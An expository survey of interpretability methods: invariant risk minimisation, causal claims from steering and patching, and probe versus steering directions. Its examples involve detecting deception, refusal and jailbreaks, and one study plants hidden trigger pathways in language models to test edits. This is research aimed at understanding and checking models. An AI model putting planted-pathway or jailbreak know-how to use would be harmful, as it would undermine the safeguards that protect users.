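Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of meaningful variables. Images don't come with such a list, because individual pixels aren't plausible causes, and the entries of an activation are much the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the variables as well. Its motivating example is a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on a cow on a beach.

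Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation, which is some function of the input, such that the same classifier on top of it is the best one in every training environment. Among the representations that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest total error. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty. They minimise the sum, over environments e, of

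R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

Here Φ produces a score, R_e is the prediction error in environment e, and w is a dummy multiplier. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope is not zero and the penalty applies. The number λ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy.

In the worked regression, IRM penalizes a prediction based on X2 alone because it would need the multiplier 2/3 in one environment and 5/6 in the other. It penalizes neither X1 nor ½ X1 + ½ X2. The second has lower error, so IRM chooses it even though X2 is an effect. IRM has no counterpart to the intersection step.

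Arjovsky and colleagues use the same equations but also let the noise in Y vary between environments. When X1 and that noise both have variance 10, the best weights on X1 and X2 are 1/11 and 10/11. When both variances are 20, the weights become 1/21 and 20/21. X1 alone is the only useful stable predictor. Invariant causal prediction would reject it here, because the errors in predicting Y from X1 have a different variance in each environment. IRM keeps it, since it only requires the average of Y for a given value of the representation to stay the same across environments.

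The best-known experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) trained a network to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each image was also colored, and the color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test, because the network had learned color. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where a perfect classifier that ignored color would score 75%.

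### How invariance training fails

The digit experiment has one misleading cue and two environments that expose it, but real data have many cues. Suppose deceptive answers are longer and more formal than honest ones, by 3 units of length and 1 of formality in one dataset, and by 1 of length and 3 of formality in another. Neither difference is stable, but the sum of length and formality is 4 units higher for deceptive answers in both datasets, so it looks like an invariant feature. In a third dataset, where deceptive answers are shorter and less formal than honest ones, using a higher sum as a sign of deception would give the wrong prediction.

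Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear representations. If there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor, apart from degenerate cases. With as many or fewer, the solution with the lowest error relies on unstable features, and some solutions that use only unstable features do better in training than the invariant predictor. Nobody knows how many unstable features an activation with thousands of entries carries, but there are presumably more than the handful of contexts in a typical probing study.

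For nonlinear representations, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on data far enough away, so a nearly perfect score on the IRM objective does not ensure stability elsewhere. The construction doesn't prove that training would find such a predictor.

The penalty used in practice can fail to detect that a predictor isn't invariant. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the digit problem to two binary cues. One agreed with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other agreed 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test. The invariant predictor had a test loss of 0.18 and ordinary training had 0.28, but the version of IRM with a single multiplier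 had 0.38. That version checks only whether rescaling all the scores at once would help, so it can miss that a particular score means different things in different environments. Kamath and colleagues show that even infinitely many training environments don't always fix this.

No version of the invariance requirement can exclude a cue that never varies, such as an instruction to lie that accompanies every deceptive answer in every training context. Li and Xie (2025) point out in *Feature Matching Intervention* that with only one environment, invariant risk minimization (IRM) reduces to ordinary training. They also warn that invariance does not always imply causality.

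### Tests on text

Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments are close to probing, because they trained only a linear classifier on sentence representations from DistilBERT, a small language model that they left unchanged. They created shortcuts in three datasets, using three different mechanisms. In one case, they inserted the word "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews, so that the word matched the label for 70% of reviews in one environment and 90% in the other. The word never matched the label in the test reviews. Ordinary training classified 11.7% of the test reviews correctly, while IRM classified 67.2% correctly.

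IRM did better in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data. It also helped with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed that correlation in the test data, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM.

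These results are better than the theory might suggest, but the researchers knew each shortcut and built environments in which its strength varied. They also chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on reversed data, which someone facing an unknown shift wouldn't have. In that search, ordinary training beat IRM at every noise level when the shortcut came from a hidden common cause. They also review earlier studies that used naturally occurring environments, such as genres of text, and found little or no consistent benefit.

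A stronger penalty can also remove useful information. In film reviews with actors' names inserted as misleading cues, a strong penalty cut the accuracy lost to a misleading name from 18.6 points to 4.9, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. With a weaker penalty, overall accuracy was 74.5%, but the model still lost 14.6 points to misleading names.

One of the three datasets contained plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. When the test reversed the link between the inserted words and the genres, IRM raised accuracy from 14.7% to 72.8%, so it was using features much more stable than that shortcut. But Grunenwald and colleagues describe a task in which a film's genre shapes the words of its description. The stable features were therefore effects of the genre, and rewriting the description would not have changed it.

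## What does a causal effect prove about a direction?

Interpretability researchers can change any number inside a model and rerun it on the same input, which most scientists can't do with the systems they study. Steering and ablation both work this way, so it is fairly easy to test whether a direction affects behaviour. It is harder to say what the effect shows about the direction.

### Pearl's three rungs

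The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Evidence from one rung can't by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request.

The bottom rung is association. Researchers collect prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and find that the activations at some layer predict which is which, so P(refusal | activation) differs from P(refusal). This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model from Google. A linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information that such probes rely on hardly affected its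 ability to predict words.

On the middle rung, intervention, researchers set the activation to a chosen value and see whether the refusal rate changes. In Pearl's notation, the new rate is P(refusal | do(activation = a)), where "do" means that the value was set, not just observed. A change shows that intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because intervening elsewhere might work equally well. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal.

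Counterfactuals, the top rung, apply only to single cases. For example, after a jailbreak has worked, we might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary interventions can't establish counterfactuals, which also require a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes.

This requirement seems too strict for raw activations. Researchers have the weights, so they can rerun the prompt with the same random seed and keep everything else fixed. The requirement matters more for counterfactuals about concepts. To know what the model would have done if it had judged the request harmful, we would need to know which activations that judgement would have produced.

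### What the evidence can settle

Joshi and colleagues also borrow three terms from statistics. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in the refusal rate on a given set of prompts when someone adds 3d at layer 20. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and so belong to one equivalence class until someone tests them with a magnet. An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses consistent with the test results give it the same value.

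A steering experiment measures how a direction affects the refusal rate, but it usually doesn't identify which concept the direction carries. Suppose the honest answers used to fit a direction were also more formal than the dishonest ones. The data would then be equally consistent with the direction carrying honesty or formality. Steering may not help, since it could make answers both more honest and more formal. To distinguish the two, researchers need to test the direction in contexts where honesty and formality don't go together, using informal honest answers and formal lies.

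Joshi and colleagues surveyed interpretability papers and found that most of the claims that could be read as too strong were one rung above their evidence, typically because a paper described an intervention with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". But 12.4% of all claims were two rungs above their evidence, as when a paper uses only a probe to claim that the model "encodes" something.

The total fell from 53.5% to 47% when Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps based only on conventional verbs or the word "the". Language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately with one another.

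### Does the edit change only its target?

Woodward requires that an intervention affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Whether steering meets this condition depends on what the supposed cause is. If it is the activation's position along d, adding 3d changes that position by 3 and leaves every perpendicular component alone, so the condition holds. If it is a concept, such as whether the model takes a request to be harmful, the condition holds only if d carries that concept and nothing else that affects the output, which is what the experiment was supposed to show.

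Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, report an edit that affects two concepts, validity and plausibility. They gave language models short arguments such as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats." This argument is valid because its conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is implausible. Models often confuse the two properties. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly judged all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones.

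Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for validity and another for plausibility. In late layers, each vector could flip nearly all of the model's judgements on its own task. In some of those layers, each also flipped many judgements on the other task. Testing the validity vector only on validity would have shown that it worked, but not that it also changed judgements of plausibility. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. At a cosine of 0.6, moving an activation 5 units along the validity direction also moves it 3 units along the plausibility direction.

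The edit may be imprecise and change two concepts that the model normally represents separately. But plausibility may also influence the model's judgments of validity, in which case the cross-effect reflects how the model reasons. There is some evidence for this second explanation. Across models and prompts, the bias towards plausible conclusions tended to be stronger when the validity and plausibility vectors were more similar.

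The model's judgements of validity and plausibility are partly separable, though. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on the plausibility task from the mean on the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The plausibility bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility fully determines the verdict, and accuracy rose slightly.

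An edit can also produce activations that the model never computes on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate has a normal value. They found activations like this with three common intervention methods, including one that moves activations along a difference in means.

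A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if it triggers computations that never run on ordinary inputs, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Which computation stops a model from lying may not matter if the goal is only to stop it, but it does matter for explaining why the model lies.

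### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Researchers can also patch along a single direction v, which copies only a·v, the activation a's position along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't use that direction. Here is the paper's example with the coordinates renamed.

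The network takes a number x, computes the activation (h1, h2, h3) = (x, x, 0) and outputs h1 + 2·h3, which equals x. So h1 carries x to the output. The value of h2 is also x, but it does not affect the output. Changing h3 would change the output, although the network always sets h3 to 0.

The network's activation is (−1, −1, 0) on x = −1 and (1, 1, 0) on x = 1. Suppose we run the network on x = −1 and patch in the position along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 from the run on x = 1. That position is −1/√2 on x = −1 and 1/√2 on x = 1, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2·v = (0, 1, 1). The activation becomes (−1, 0, 1), and the output becomes −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

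| Patched from x = 1 | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| h1 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| h2 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| h3 | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Position along v | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along v has the same effect as patching h1, even though h1 still holds −1. The patch takes the difference in h2 between the two inputs and adds part of it to h3, which affects the output. No input produces the resulting activation, (−1, 0, 1).

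Checking for stability across contexts would not reveal the problem. In ordinary runs, a·v = x/√2, so a probe along v recovers x exactly for every input. Patching along v also works between any two inputs. The direction therefore passes both the detection test and the effect test on every input the network can receive.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the neurons inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to matter little for this task.

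Patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. Without the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching all the block's neurons at once gave −8%, meaning the preference grew slightly. By contrast, a direction trained on the model's full activations after that layer scored 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6% on comparable tests. A score above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

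### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the test of dropping a direction's disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the good direction is h1, or (1, 0, 0). Its disconnected part is (0.8, 0, −0.4), which changes h1 + 2·h3 by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Patching with the remainder, (0.2, 0, 0.4), moves the output only from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the full effect.

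This result depends on the length of the remainder. In this network, rescaling the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it makes the loss larger. The rescaled remainder is about (0.45, 0, 0.89), and patching along it moves the output to 1. The same is true of v, so both directions pass the rescaled test. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than h1. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't pick out the good direction here.

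They also point out that the network can be seen as copying its input in two ways. Its output is the same as

h1 + (h2 + h3) + (h3 − h2) = x + x − x.

In this description, h2 + h3 is a second copy of x, and h3 − h2 normally cancels it. Patching along v changes the copy but not the term that cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that v looks meaningful in such coordinates, and that calling it illusory in the tiny network is somewhat artificial.

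Wu and colleagues find the evidence from real models weak. In GPT-2, the patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. When they ran the search themselves, it succeeded 70% of the time on the full activations and 4% in the feed-forward block, so it did point to the right place. They add that log-odds can exaggerate small effects. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the preference in log-odds without changing the prediction.

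Makelov and colleagues also used directions to change factual answers, for example by making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reply that it may have learned only to return the other fact's answer. Researchers should train directions on many examples and test them on new ones.

The reply seriously weakens the factual experiment and the test as a general rule, but the name task is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues did test that direction on new names and sentence templates. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which removed anything the block had learned. They argue that such directions probably exist in any feed-forward block between two parts of a model that communicate about a feature. It would be surprising if all those blocks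 contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel.

Most steering vectors act on the full activations, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through its full activation, so no signal they pass on there can bypass the activation being patched.

### How often do edits use the wrong mechanism?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an unusual activation could trigger them. Liu and Chen could tell whether an edit's success had depended on the pathways by repeating the edit with them switched off.

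Distributed alignment search was very good at finding these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the search was trained with the more visible kinds of pathway present, the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of its successes. This makes sense because the search selects directions for their effect on the output. A difference in means isn't selected that way, so it is less likely to depend on such a pathway.

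On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to stay closer to natural activations than the others did, so measuring distance from natural activations was a poor way to catch them. The AUROC for detecting them was only 0.21 to 0.46 with two common distance measures.

Liu and Chen got better results from a check on later layers. They reran each edit while keeping every later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on activity outside those ranges. The check's AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but the check was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

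In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one search on a grammar task, but Liu and Chen had barred that search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Wrong mechanisms that can be detected through out-of-range neurons therefore seem rare in ordinary experiments, and more of a risk when an optimiser has to search directions that are less likely to carry the signal.

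### Several explanations can pass

An edit can use the model's ordinary computation and still be consistent with several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

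Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps of either of two candidate algorithms. A match passed only if swapping those values between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who stopped at the first one would have had perfect causal evidence for one explanation without knowing that many others passed the same test.

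The median number of competing perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently from these tiny networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

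*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) covers five traits in two models. Adding perpendicular vectors to a steering vector, or extracting it by another method, gave directions with equivalent effects on behaviour. This can happen if later layers respond only to movement along one direction, r. Adding r + u then has the same effect as adding r, for any u perpendicular to r. If u is three times as long as r, the cosine between r and r + u is only 0.32.

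Varied prompts did not separate the equivalent vectors either. If r and r + u have the same effect in every context, testing whether the effect transfers to new contexts can't distinguish them. Steering still works, but the result is a reason not to single out one vector as the concept. The experiments didn't test whether requiring invariance or sparsity when fitting the vector would narrow the choice.

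### Which controls help

Random directions of the same length, like those in Luikham's experiment, are only a minimal control, because a random vector spreads its length over thousands of dimensions and may barely change the ones that later layers use. A fairer control would scale up the random edit until it harms the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the real edit does, and then compare the two on the target behaviour.

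Neither comparison shows that the edit is specific to one concept. Testing that requires directions for other concepts, preferably fitted on similar material. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted one for whether one word names a broader category than another, as "dog" does for "labrador", using the words from their arguments. They fitted another for whether a request is harmless. Both directions had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector, so validity's overlap with plausibility wasn't just a result of both tasks having two possible answers. A stricter test would add these control vectors at the same strength and count how many validity judgements they flip.

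Testing a vector on unrelated behaviours can reveal side effects that the target task hides. If a vector meant to reduce deception also makes the model refuse harmless requests or get sums wrong, the model may lie less only because it is less capable or more cautious. The most informative behaviours to test are those governed by another concept the vector could plausibly represent. For a deception vector, these might include writing fiction, making honest mistakes and using a formal style.

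Researchers who find a direction with an optimiser should rerun the search after randomising the weights of the component that contains it. If the new search finds an equally effective direction, the original direction's effect is little evidence of what the model learned. Researchers can also compare the effect of patching the direction with that of patching the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did.

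Finally, adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, while removing it tests whether the behavior depends on it. If adding a direction causes refusals, it is sufficient under those conditions, but the model may normally refuse by another route. The model may also normally use a direction even if removing it has no effect, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate when one is disabled.

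## Is the direction that best detects a concept also the one that best changes behaviour?

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best changes behaviour, even when the model represents the concept along a single line. So if a researcher steers with the weight vector of a good deception probe and little happens, the model may still use what the probe detects.

### How a probe handles noise

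Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Honest answers centre on (0, 0) and deceptive ones on (1, 0), so the difference in means, Δμ, is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1. Their covariance is 0.8 because something unrelated to deception, such as the answer's formality, tends to raise or lower both together. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about deception.

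An answer at (0.9, 0.9) looks deceptive only if we ignore its second coordinate. That coordinate is high, which suggests that the answer is unusually formal, and this much formality adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the first coordinate on average. Subtracting 0.72 leaves 0.18, which is close to the honest mean. The best probe makes the same correction for every answer by scoring it as the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. The probe therefore points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from Δμ.

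If the two clouds are Gaussian and have the same shape, the best probe is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and Δμ is the difference between the class means. In the example, the corrected score has variance 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. The gap between the class means is still 1, so the AUROC rises from about 0.76 to 0.88.

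Brain researchers have the same problem when they interpret electrode recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives them equally large weights, even though the second contains no brain signal. Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter, and they call the trace that the signal leaves in each channel its pattern. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the filter, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern because it shows which channels the signal reaches.

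They prove that a single filter w has the pattern Σₓw, up to scale, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data with the classes mixed together. In the example with equally many honest and deceptive answers, the gap between the classes raises the first variance to 1.25, and Σₓw = (1.25 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0). This points along Δμ, so the difference in means is the pattern and the probe is the filter. The pattern and filter point the same way if the clouds are round. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same difference in a simulation of concept vectors for neural networks, where only the pattern recovered the true concept direction.

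Which vector steers better depends on the later layers. If they respond only to the first coordinate, a step along the probe has 78% of the effect of an equally long step along Δμ, and it also changes the second coordinate. If they compute the same score as the probe, the step along the probe has 28% more effect than the one along Δμ.

### Probing and steering along one path

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness they used true and false answers to the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, and for sentiment 2,000 Yelp reviews. Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker moved gradually from one end to the other, using the directions

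(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance and makes the covariances matter less. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives (1, −0.07), which is almost Δμ. They needed some λ in any case, because they had fewer examples than dimensions and Σ therefore had no inverse. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension.

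Sadeghi and Becker measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". A direction could have a larger effect simply because it disturbed the model more, so they also measured how much steering along each direction changed the next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared all directions at strengths that produced the same change in those predictions.

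The table gives steering effects as fractions of the effect of Δμ.

| Concept | Model | AUROC of best probe | Steering at λ = τ | Steering at 10τ | Steering at 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
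| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

The best probes lay between τ and 3τ, and the strongest steering directions lay between 10τ and 316τ. Δμ itself was a worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. The extreme case was Gemma, whose Δμ barely separated true from false answers (0.596) or positive from negative reviews (0.631), even though steering along it worked.

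Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of directions. The best directions for steering were nearer Δμ than the best directions for detection in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where Δμ didn't steer at all. For each task, they compared the range of directions that were statistically as good as the best one. Their rule allows the two ranges to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they were completely separate. The result is very consistent, though the 60 combinations are not independent tests because they come from only three models and two datasets.

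The assumption that only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour explains much of this. Directions near the probe end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit on side effects allows pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the assumption predicts 0.38 of the effect of Δμ at λ = τ and 0.74 at 10τ. The measured values were 0.21 and 0.74. The assumption also correctly predicts where steering peaks in all six cases. However, it underestimates the effects on sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so something besides the part along Δμ must affect behaviour there.

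The sentiment results are less certain than the table suggests. The probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same text, the direction at λ = τ had only 22–54% of the effect of Δμ, and the advantage of intermediate directions remained only in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts weakened Δμ so much that the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ. In all six combinations, the best steering direction was still closer to Δμ than the best probe was, but this doesn't show that Δμ itself is the best vector to steer with.

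For a third concept, whether the model lacks the answer to a trivia question, steering with the probe worked almost as well as steering with Δμ in Qwen and equally well in Gemma. In Qwen, the probe increased the share of uncertain errors on which the model abstained by 28 percentage points, and Δμ increased it by 30. In Gemma, both increased it by 18 points. The difference was larger in LLaMA, where the probe increased it by 32 points and Δμ by 44.

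Sadeghi and Becker point out that a shift in log-probabilities may not change a model's answer, and that directions that disturb neutral sentences equally may not disturb the task equally. They also compute their directions from a formula, and a trained logistic probe may give different ones. They tested truthfulness on a single dataset, and their largest model has 12 billion parameters.

### When the difference in means steers the wrong way

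In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about matched real ones. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question gave a direction that separated them perfectly. But adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for refusing, with a cosine of −0.06.

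The distinction between filters and patterns doesn't explain this, because here the difference in means is the vector that fails. A likelier reason is that detection and control had different targets. The detection target was whether the place in the question exists, and the control target was refusal. A model can detect that a place doesn't exist without that leading it to refuse. Galeone and colleagues also found similar angles between detection and refusal directions in four models (using detection directions taken from the output weights), although one model refused all the invented questions and another made up answers to about 70% of them. The angle alone therefore doesn't show whether a model acts on what it detects.

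One vector both detected a behaviour and changed it. Gemma wraps data in code formatting unless told not to. The output weights for the two possible opening tokens give a direction that detects this choice, and adding that direction reverses the choice on every test query. Even in this favourable case, the method of finding a direction mattered a great deal, because a direction computed from the activations on formatted and unformatted answers was nearly perpendicular to the first.

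*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports equally small overlaps in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for the values that a text emphasises had cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 with directions meant to produce that emphasis. But its causal test changed the persona in the prompt, so it is weaker evidence about steering activations.

### Moving the vectors to another model

If detecting a concept and changing behaviour require different vectors, the difference should show up when researchers transfer those vectors between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models, using neutral text without concept labels. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B can be applied to it directly. A probe turns an activation into a score, so using A's probe in B requires mapping B's activation back to A and scoring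 it there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the map from B to A.

Steering vectors and probes both worked much worse when transferred between models with the wrong rule. Gemma's Δμ had 62–81% of the effect of the other models' own Δμ when transferred to them with the rule for steering vectors, but almost no effect when transferred with the rule for probes. Probes transferred to Gemma with the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17% of their performance above chance.

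With the right rules, a transferred probe kept 81–91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance, while a transferred Δμ kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 cases. This somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because AUROC can't rise above 1 and understates losses near that limit. On a scale that measures the separation between the classes directly, probes kept 65–79% and did better in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed beforehand. The experiment is only weak evidence that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

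In two of the cases, the sentiment Δμ transferred into Gemma had a cosine of −0.17 or −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, yet it still had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own. Most of Gemma's own vector apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. Comparing the steering vectors by cosine would have missed that they have similar effects.

### A geometry in which the two vectors coincide

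Park and colleagues connect reading and writing mathematically at a model's last step, where the probability of a word is proportional to exp(a·γ). Here a is the final activation and γ is the word's vector. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore a·(γ_queen − γ_king), so the difference between the two word vectors can be used to read gender. The vector for writing gender must raise those odds without changing others, such as the odds of "King" over "king".

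Suppose the reading vector for gender is (1, 0) and the one for capitalisation is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds for gender by 1, but it also raises those for capitalisation by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the log-odds for gender by 0.8 and leaves those for capitalisation unchanged, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The right vector for writing gender is therefore about 37 degrees from the right one for reading it. The difference here comes from tilting the writing vector to avoid side effects, whereas in the earlier example it came from tilting the reading vector to avoid noise.

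Park and colleagues relate reading vectors to writing vectors by redefining angles. They replace the ordinary dot product r·s with r·Ms, and choose the matrix M so that concepts that can vary independently, like gender and capitalisation, count as perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product. They prove that, given enough such concepts, M turns each reading vector into the matching writing vector. In the example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). It turns the reading vector (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), which points the same way as the writing vector (0.8, −0.6).

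In practice, they estimate M as the inverse covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. When they used this estimate to convert a gender vector and added the result to LLaMA-2's activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

This removes the conflict in one sense. Rewriting the last step in stretched coordinates leaves the outputs exactly the same and lets one vector both detect the concept and change behaviour. The angle between the reading and writing vectors therefore depends partly on coordinates that training leaves arbitrary. But anyone who works with the model's actual activations still has to know M and add the converted vector, so the theory does more to show how to convert one vector into the other than to justify using a single vector.

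The translation is also hard to apply to deception, which has no word pairs like "king" and "queen". It covers only the final step, while researchers usually steer in the middle layers. Even there, M has as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing their values.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that keeping the odds between "king" and "King" fixed doesn't keep their probabilities fixed, because unrelated words can gain at the expense of both. Their method, dual steering, converts the probe into a steering direction using the inverse covariance of the word vectors under the model's current prediction. It takes a small step in that direction, then recomputes the direction. They prove that the ideal version reaches a chosen probe score with the least change to the predicted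 distribution, measured by KL divergence.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* tested a probe for third-person verbs in Gemma-3-4B, using a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding the probe directly gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering converts the probe into a steering vector, and the conversion depends on the current prediction, so the same probe needs a different steering vector in each context. The paper shows this only for the final step, but it is a reason to doubt that a good steering vector should be the same everywhere.

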